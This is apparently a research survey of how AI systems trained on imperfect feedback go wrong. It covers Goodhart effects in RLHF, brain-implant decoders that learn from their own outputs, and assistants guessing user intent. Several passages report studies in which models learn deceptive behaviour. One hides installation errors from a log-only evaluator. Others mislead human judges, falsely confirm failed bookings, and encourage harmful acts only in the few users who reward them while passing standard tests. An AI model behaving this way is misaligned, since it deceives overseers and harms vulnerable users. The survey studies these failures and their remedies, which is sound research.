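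*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version for a system that accepts only options whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the estimates are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values do, then as the threshold rises indefinitely, the average true value of the accepted options approaches that of a random option. If the errors are independent but have a light enough tail, that average grows without limit, provided that the true values have no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

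### Why a low average error isn't enough

The examples so far assume the software is equally unreliable about every option, but in practice its estimates tend to be most accurate for options that appear often in its data. Suppose one arrangement accounts for 1 record in 1,000, and the software overrates it by 10 but is exactly right about all the others. Its average error over the records is 0.01, so a test on held-out records would show almost no error. If the rare arrangement is worth −5 and the best of the others is worth 4, the software estimates the rare one at 5, so the robot picks it and the regret is 9.

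The average error does set a limit on the regret:

regret ≤ average error / smallest share of the records that any option has

The software chooses wrongly only if it overrates the option it picks or underrates the best one, and the two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. Here regret can be at most 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, which is the average error divided by the rarest option's share of the data. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but the rarer that option is, the lower the error must be. An AI assistant can write far more replies than any dataset contains, so most replies have a share of zero, and no average error is low enough to guarantee low regret.

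Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, software fits a reward function (the "reward model") to their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards outputs that score highly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this method can fail even when the reward function has a known, simple form. The estimated reward function approaches the true one in the directions that the data cover, but in one case with only four actions, picking the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't sufficient, because optimisation changes which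 outputs the system produces.

Recent training runs show the same pattern. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model being trained began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to reason about legal questions. On 320 held-out examples, training turned 141 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to the maximum.

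### How far should a system optimise?

One remedy is to optimise less. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the system for departing from how it behaved before this training. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is high when the system often does things it used to do very rarely. If a robot used to pick among 100 arrangements at random and now always picks the same one, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

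The penalty works well when the errors follow a bell curve. To raise the average estimate by 10 in the earlier example, the robot would need a divergence of at least 25. With the heavy-tailed errors, about one option in five billion is overrated by 1,000 or more. If the robot could find these options and choose them just 1% of the time, its average estimate would rise by about 15 with a divergence of only about 0.17, but the woman would gain almost nothing.

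Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some behaviour always scores arbitrarily highly while staying arbitrarily close to the old behaviour and being no more useful. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, weakening the penalty for departing from the old behaviour can make the system arbitrarily useful. But they think independence fails in practice, and they note that training wouldn't necessarily find the useless high-scoring behaviour. Capping the reward would rule that behaviour out.

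Most tests for heavy tails in two open reward models suggested light ones. There was also a search for text that one of the models would greatly overrate. Using the best text from that search 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they don't show that other sources of reward are safe.

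How far it is worth optimising also depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the problem as a choice among options whose true values follow a bell curve, much like the bed example. They proved that the expected gain over the old behaviour can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of options relevant to a given request. If σ is 1, a thousand relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000) limit the gain to 3.9, and a million limit it to 5.4. A thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the limit by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow only in step with log(pM), because further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

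In tests on language models with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. However, a large reward model replaced the people and also scored the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors that human evaluators would share.

An assistant that writes several replies and always sends the one with the highest score is especially likely to send an overrated reply. It could instead choose at random, with better odds for replies with higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a tighter limit on regret for this weighted random choice when the reward model is poor enough to cause overoptimisation. When the reward model is good, choosing this way gives up some of its benefit.

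### Approval from someone who saw only the log

The errors described so far came from too little data or an imperfect model. Another kind arises when the people who give feedback see only part of what happened. A carer may rate a night's care by whether the patient was quiet, but a patient who can't call out is quiet even when she is uncomfortable.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, distinguish the true value of what a system does from the value it appears to have to a person with limited evidence. Standard RLHF trains the system to maximise the apparent value. They define two harmful effects by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

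- Deceptive inflation means that the system raises its apparent value while making people overestimate it more, on average.
- Overjustification means that the system does worse in reality while making people underestimate it less, on average.

They proved that training for appearance leads to at least one of these effects when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees and the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour.

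In the main example, an assistant installs a driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, which subtracts another point if the installation fails. The total is therefore 11 for a success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure, and 1 for stopping after the driver.

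If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. If she considers the two equally probable, she values such a log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, which is better than the −4 of an open failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

The table compares this case with one in which CUDA rarely installs and the evaluator is much more suspicious:

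| What the assistant does | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator would probably take the silent log for a hidden failure. Training therefore rewards the assistant for attempting an installation that usually fails, to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. More suspicion would have helped in the first case, because above about 83% the choice that looks best to the evaluator, showing errors, is also the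 best one. But suspicion causes the problem in the second case, so a designer can't solve both just by telling evaluators to be more suspicious.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for what the evaluator saw. They gave the learning software her exact beliefs about what a silent log might mean. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose badly, the corrected version chose the best action in three. The researchers attribute one success to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't fully determine what the evaluator wanted. The correction failed in the first case in the table because a successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages were switched off, so her feedback can't show how much she values each kind of success. A real evaluator's beliefs would also be much harder to specify.

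### People who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them self-described teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

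The reading model trained with one of two reward models, which imitated either general preferences between chatbot replies or people's judgements of answers and arguments like these. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Each task used 250 questions. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes before and after RLHF:

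| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more correct. With the specific reward model, their judgments were less accurate than chance. They weren't paying less attention, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

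After RLHF, the reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs were harder to read but better at passing the evaluators' tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, although it usually failed the evaluator's first test.

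Wen and colleagues present this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models, which didn't receive the passages, could only judge how plausible the argument sounded.

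Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer language model but cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed near chance. But accuracy no longer fell as training raised the reward, so the missing information can't entirely explain the original result.

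The replication did not include the study with human evaluators, the training with the specific reward model or the programming task, in which the software had cut off roughly a third of the problems. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but the size of that effect is probably a poor guide to RLHF when the model and its judge have the information they need. The original result is more relevant to cases where neither has it, as may happen when a robot and a carer both have to guess whether a silent patient is comfortable.

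### Caution, targeted feedback and fuller evidence

A cautious system allows for how unreliable each estimate is. Suppose one arrangement has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has 3.5 with a standard error of 2. A robot that subtracts two standard errors from each estimate gets 2 and −0.5, so it picks the first. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls such a rule pessimistic and calls the rule of picking the highest estimate greedy.

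Zhu and colleagues proved that a pessimistic rule succeeds in their four-action case, with regret that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Their general guarantee requires data that cover the best action well. If carers have always kept a patient's head low, a pessimistic robot will tend to keep it low too, even if she, like the locked-in man, would want it very high. Pessimism makes no difference in the original bed example, because the software is equally unreliable about all 100 arrangements and so subtracts the same amount from each.

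Developers can identify unreliable estimates by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. But if all the models learned from evaluators who saw only the log, they may all overrate hidden failures, and their agreement would then be misleading.

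Another approach is to collect feedback on the behaviour that optimisation produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares a system's behaviour under its current reward function with a reference system's behaviour, and uses people's feedback to correct the reward function. It proves limits on total regret under several assumptions. The method would quickly expose a reward model that overrates apologies, because people would see the apologies and object. It would be less effective against hidden failures if the evaluators still saw only the log.

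In that case, evaluators need to see more. In the experiments by Chandna and colleagues, restoring the full passages raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. Both the language model and its judge received the passages, so the benefit can't be credited to the judge alone. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Few real tasks come with an answer key, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full information with many that require fewer resources.

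A method for detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model, which nobody had trained to deceive. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

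## Can a system's guesses change the evidence, or the person?

Many decoders and assistants keep learning while people use them. If a system learns from its own guesses, an early mistake can enter the record that engineers later use to check the system. The guesses can also influence the person, who may come to want what the system offers. In both cases, the system will appear to serve the person better over time, whether or not it does.

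### A record that contains only tea

The drinks robot from the first example has a prior of 0.8 for tea and a decoder that is right 70% of the time, so it serves tea every afternoon, including the one in five when the woman wants water.

Suppose the robot logs each drink it serves as the drink she wanted, and after 100 afternoons the software sets a new prior from the log. The log contains 100 teas, so the prior for water is now zero. Two "water" readings in a row used to be enough to get her water, but now no number of them can raise its probability above zero. An engineer who compares the robot's choices with the log finds 100% agreement, but the robot is still right on only 80% of afternoons.

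A common precaution is to add one imaginary afternoon for each drink, which keeps every prior above zero. The prior for water is then 1 in 102, and she needs six "water" readings in a row instead of two.

It works better to log the probabilities instead of the winner. After a "water" reading the robot logs 0.37 for water, and after a "tea" reading it logs 0.10. If she wants water on 20% of afternoons, the decoder reports "water" on 38% of them, and the logged values average

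0.38 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.20

so the prior stays correct. If she starts to want water half the time, the average rises to 0.23 in the first round and approaches 0.5 over many rounds.

This depends on the decoder still being right 70% of the time. If an electrode fails and the decoder reports "water" on half of all afternoons regardless of what she wants, the prior also drifts towards 0.5, although her habits haven't changed. The readings are the same in both cases, so the software can't distinguish a change in her habits from a fault in the electrode.

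### Learning from sentences that a language model corrected

An implant's decoder needs regular retraining because the implant's signals drift. Electrodes move, hardware wears out, and neurons can change their firing rates within minutes. Usually, the user stops and copies prompted sentences to give the decoder new examples with known answers.

In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid these interruptions with pseudo-labels, a system's own outputs treated as correct answers. Their participant was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who wrote by attempting to move his hand. A neural network estimated each letter from his brain activity, and two language models turned the letters into a likely sentence. The software then treated that sentence as what he had meant and recalibrated the network on it. Recalibration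 took about nine seconds after each sentence.

Unlike the tea log, these labels contain information that the network didn't have. If the network outputs "the wether is cold", a language model can supply the missing letter, and the network learns from the correction. When the researchers used the network's uncorrected output as labels instead, 19.2% of letters were wrong after recalibration, compared with 4.8% when the language models corrected the labels.

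The participant used the system about once a month for 403 days. In each of 15 sessions, the researchers compared the frozen original decoder with a copy that kept updating. The frozen decoder got 26.5% of words wrong and the updated one 6.2%. In a later analysis of recordings from days 28 to 228, which tested all the methods on the same sentences, the error rates were 23.2% for the frozen decoder and 3.7% for the updated one. Training on the true sentences would have lowered the updated decoder's error rate to 2.1%, so mistakes in the pseudo-labels added about 1.6 percentage points.

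Fan and colleagues mixed each day's sentences with recordings from earlier days so that a few bad labels couldn't dominate the training. They added random noise to the recordings to make the network less sensitive to small shifts in firing rates. They also stopped each update once the network fitted the labels reasonably well, because with further training it began to reproduce errors in the labels.

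None of these safeguards compares a label with what the man meant. The researchers could make that comparison only because he was copying sentences from a screen, so they knew what he was trying to write, even though the updates didn't use that information. He could also speak, and he told them when he had finished each sentence.

The language models may find it harder to correct sentences that someone writes for herself at home. If they keep changing "pan" to "pen", the decoder learns to read her "a" as an "e" in that word. Other words containing "a" will limit the damage, but a friend's unusual name could disappear from her messages. When Fan and colleagues put random wrong letters into the labels, the decoder's errors rose almost in proportion. A language model's mistakes tend towards common words, so they may be less likely than random ones to cancel out.

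Fan and colleagues expect better electrodes and frequent use to keep the labels accurate enough for the method to work indefinitely. The year of results makes this plausible for people who write ordinary sentences, but those results come from one man.

### Learning from sentences that the user confirmed

The speech implant that Casey Harrell uses at home learns from sentences he has marked as correct, usually by looking at a button. According to Card and colleagues, each new sentence has a 67% chance of going into the training data. The software holds back the rest and keeps an update only if the decoder does better on them. Harrell can also begin the day with up to 20 prompted sentences. In the earlier study by Card and colleagues, he asked for this kind of recalibration only three times in 29 sessions of personal use, and it took about seven and a half minutes each time.

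His ratings keep some errors out of the training data that a system trusting every output would include. For example, the nonsense the decoder produced while he slept stays out because he never marked it correct. But sentences he gives up on stay out too, so the decoder gets less training on the sentences that are hardest for it to decode. He also labels the held-back sentences, so if he often overlooked the same small error, the software would count reproducing it as a success.

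| Source of labels | What the person has to do | What has to keep working | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's corrections | Use the device regularly | A decoder accurate enough for the language model to repair its output | Plausible wrong words become labels |
| User's confirmation | Read and rate each sentence | A way to respond, preferably one that doesn't use the same electrodes | Ratings stop, or the decoder misreads them |
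| Prompted sentences | Stop and attempt each prompt | Sight or hearing, and attention | The label is a sentence she didn't attempt |

If Harrell lost control of his eyes, he would probably have to confirm sentences with the cursor, which takes its signal from the same electrodes as his speech. A change in the signal could then both garble a sentence and falsely confirm it. Prompted sentences would still provide known answers to check the system against, as long as he could perceive the prompts and try to say them.

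A second, simpler decoder might help. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* describes a man with ALS who used a speech decoder for three months without recalibration, and suggests that such a decoder could start calibration sessions for a more sophisticated but less stable one. The person might also use it to confirm sentences. A decoder that never retrains can't be trained on its own errors, though its accuracy could still decline.

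### When the user adapts too

Users change how they produce the signal. Harrell was told to control the cursor by trying to move his right hand as if it held a mouse. Over time he stopped thinking about his hand and relied on what he called "intuition". When the user and the decoder both adjust, the process is called co-adaptation, and it usually helps the user. Harrell still wanted the cursor to reach the same buttons, and he found an easier way to get it there. Researchers can check this with a cued task, because the target doesn't depend on the user or the decoder.

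Manipulation changes what a person wants, or how she judges the result, in a way she would object to if she understood it. A system can then get better ratings because she has become easier to satisfy.

Harrell noticed that his decoder did worse on very short sentences, so a user might learn to say "please stop doing that now" instead of "stop", even though she still wants the same thing. But if she stops talking about a friend because the decoder always gets his name wrong, the device has changed what she talks about, though nobody intended it. A cued task wouldn't reveal this because the examiner chooses the sentences.

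### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of decision-making, which has one fixed reward function, to cover people whose preferences change. In the extended model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

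In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this now and would value it at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who values it at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories are worth:

- −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the preferences he has at each moment
- −300 by the preferences he started with
- +300 by the preferences he ends with

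In the carer's case, the software couldn't tell which of two reward functions was hers. Here it could know all of Bob's preferences, before and after, and still have to be told which ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Rewards the system for making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Gives her earlier objections no weight |
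| Those she has at the start | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't influence them | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Her immediate reaction only | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can achieve |
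| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have, all of which must favour the system's behaviour over inaction | May allow only inaction if the sets disagree |

Serving the preferences she started with can go badly wrong, even though it seems cautious. One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

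Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that considers only Bob's next reaction has no reason to displease him at first, but it may show him clickbait every day because it ignores his later loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead can avoid clickbait, but it can also influence him in slower ways. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions. They proved that a system that maximises a person's satisfaction at each moment will influence her once it plans far enough ahead, if influencing her yields a higher long-run average reward than leaving her alone.

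Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's numbers would fit a change most people would welcome, such as a patient who hates her exercises at first and values them later. Designers therefore can't tell help from manipulation by the numbers alone, and also have to consider how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct rule exists, but they note that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without one.

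### Training on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues wrote Bob's preferences by hand. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn harmful strategies from users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

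The study used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice tasks, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
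- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which most users gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave properly with the others. It identified them from background details, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions of these users didn't reveal that they were gullible.

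Such a model is difficult to catch. If it harms only the 2%, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user). The model trained with such users as 2% of the total scored no worse than the original.

Two remedies had limited success. The researchers first added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking tasks, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by questioning the weather at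 the destination.

Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, so it could mislead a reviewer who relied on it.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The experiments show that training can find and exploit a small group of people who give such ratings, but not how large that group is in real life. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result isn't limited to Llama. The therapy and political tasks mostly involve telling people what they already want to hear. Only the advice tasks, and to some extent the attempts to discourage bookings, involve changing what users decide to do. The researchers call their advice set-up unrealistic. Their training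 was also unstable over conversations of up to ten steps, so the study provides little evidence about gradual influence.

### Evidence from real ratings and deployed assistants

Later research suggests that people's ratings reward agreement less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In most of the third collection's comparisons, however, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true.

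When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies in their own conversations. It had a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries. Training on users' votes may therefore be riskier than training on annotators' judgements, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

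An assistant can become more agreeable without retraining. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it. A language model graded the replies, and in one check it agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of the examples.

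An assistant's style can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised errors by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in longer simulated conversations and found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence of a gradual build-up than it seems, because in a conversation with ten replies, 90% of failures would come after the first even if every reply were equally likely to fail. Instructing the models to be factual made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made most of them withhold support the user deserved more often.

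Some evidence comes from products in use. *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI has rolled back updates that made its assistant too flattering, and links such behaviour to training for short-term approval. The rollbacks show that flattering versions reached the public, but not what caused the flattery or whether it changed what anyone wanted. The cause remains disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one study found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, but that the finding didn't replicate on OpenAI's models.

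*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from ChatGPT users. Some noticed the flattery and began using the assistant only for practical tasks. One user wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." If people who dislike flattery stop chatting and others get used to it, average ratings could rise even though nobody is better off. These comments can't show how common either reaction is.

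None of these studies repeats, with real people, the experiment by Williams and colleagues. That would mean training a model on those people's approval and measuring what happens to them, which Williams and colleagues avoided partly for ethical reasons.

### Checks from outside the loop

A loop is easier to detect with labels that never enter the training data. On randomly chosen afternoons, a carer could offer the woman both tea and water and note which she takes. If she wants water on 20% of afternoons, she would take tea at all ten of ten checks about 11% of the time, and at all 20 of 20 checks about 1% of the time. The carer shouldn't check only on days when the woman seems unhappy, because those days may not be typical. For an implant user who can't choose between cups, a few prompted sentences could supply the labels, as long as the decoder never trains on them.

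Engineers can also keep a frozen copy of the decoder and run it on the same recordings as the updated one. If the frozen copy outputs "pan" and the updated one outputs "pen", the updates caused the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which is right. The frozen copy will get worse as the signal drifts, and it may also do badly because the user has adapted to the newer version. Fan and colleagues could tell which of their two decoders was more accurate because they had the prompted sentences to check against.

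For an AI assistant, the frozen copy is the model as it was before training on user feedback. Developers can give both versions the same requests from pairs of imaginary users who differ in one trait, such as how much they depend on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues did this with their trained model, and its advice changed with the trait. They recommend checking conversations like those used in training, because general tests may not contain the details that trigger the harmful behaviour. Usually only the developer has the training conversations.

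Neither check shows whether the person has changed. Researchers also need a record of what people wanted before they used the system, and a comparison group, because people change their minds for other reasons too. Suppose researchers randomly give an assistant to 100 of 200 people who don't want to smoke. If 30 people with the assistant and 10 without it later want to try smoking, the assistant probably accounts for about 20 of the 30, but the researchers can't tell which 20.

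Both good and misleading arguments can change someone's mind, so evaluators also need to know how the change happened. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

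An earlier preference shouldn't automatically override a later one. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Someone other than the assistant could show her the first request and ask whether she still agrees with it. A woman who communicates only through a decoder would have to answer through the system that may have influenced her. It would help to have a record of her wishes from when she could still speak or answer with her eyes.

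## How are AI assistants' guesses about intent checked when the user cannot judge the work?

A request to an AI assistant usually leaves out most of the details, so the assistant has to guess them from context, memory and past corrections. Suppose the manager of a care home asks for "a program that reminds the carers about the medication rounds". The assistant can take the times from a rota in her files, choose text messages because she mentioned last month that nobody reads e-mail, and keep them short because she once complained about long ones.

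A user who can't read code can see that the messages arrive at eight o'clock, but not what the program will do when the clocks change or a carer's phone is off. Other users could judge the work but don't have time to read all of it, or never look where the assistant made changes.

A programmer could tell the user whether her reminder program works. But if the program sends one reminder per dose, only she can say whether she wanted a second one for carers who miss the first, and she may not know that the assistant made a choice.

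Corrections can also be hard to interpret. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified an assistant's work on code. In 135 of them (41%), the user pointed out a problem without saying what the result should be.

### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their assistants should interpret requests. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to respect "the letter and spirit of instructions", which means considering their purpose and context as well as their wording. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, this includes working to "understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

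The goals an assistant has to infer are the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, the Model Spec adds an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals an agent may pursue and the side effects it may cause.

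Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this as a guideline, which means context can override it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude should also stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can cause long delays, it should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to see and reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action.

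OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same from the reminder program. Messages should arrive at the right local time after the clocks change, even though the manager never mentioned clock changes. The assistant shouldn't reorganise her rota, even if the rota could be better. Because a missed dose can be serious, the assistant should ask her about second reminders. The main difference is that OpenAI relies more on ranked rules and Anthropic more on the model's judgement.

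These documents describe what the companies want, but neither gives the manager a way to check whether the assistant understood her. Several research groups have tested how well current systems interpret requests, and each had to find a source of correct answers other than the system itself.

### Requests that change during a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took problems with known answers, made each one a simulated user's final request, and had a language model invent what came before. The user may mention a detail late, revise an earlier one, or start with a different but related task. For example, she might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that she is vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask the assistant to book a table.

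In the main test, each kind of change occurred twice. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of school maths problems sent in a single message, but only 80.5% at the end of these conversations. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 71% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Switching tasks reduced accuracy the most. Two switches alone lowered its maths score to 87.5%, while two late details or two revisions left it at 96% or 97%.

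A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the user or understood her and then made a mistake. To separate the two, the researchers asked the older GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal during the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time when the user added two details late and 96% when she made two revisions, but only 82% when she switched tasks twice. They also gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the goal at every turn. Its accuracy on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved with a single message. Losing track of the goal therefore explains only some of the errors.

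Three of the nine models scored zero on the software tasks after the changes. This is weak evidence about intent, because at least one of them, GPT 5.1, often reached its limit on tool calls. The researchers scored only the final answer, so a model could misread the user in every earlier message and still pass. Every conversation ended with a complete, solvable problem, which real users don't always provide.

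### Speech that only sounds like a request

An assistant that listens to a room also has to work out whether anyone is asking it for anything. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu et al., 2026) tested 14 models on recorded scenes, some with sound only and some with video. In some scenes, a person wants the assistant's help but leaves part of the request unsaid, for instance by pointing and saying "this one". In others, the apparent request comes from a television or is meant for someone else in the room.

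In the sound-only scenes, 11 of the 14 models detected a request in more than half of the cases where there was none. Gemini 3.7 Flash made this mistake least often, in 16% of cases. Seed 2.0 Lite would have ranked first if these scenes had included only real requests, because it recovered 78% of the important details, more than any other model. But it also detected a request in 81% of the scenes without one.

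In the scenes with video, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 82.9% of the details that the person said aloud, but only 44.7% of those that depended on sights, other sounds or earlier conversation. Gemini may have guessed some of these, because GPT-5.4 got some of the visual details right from a transcript alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 used common sense and clues in the dialogue.

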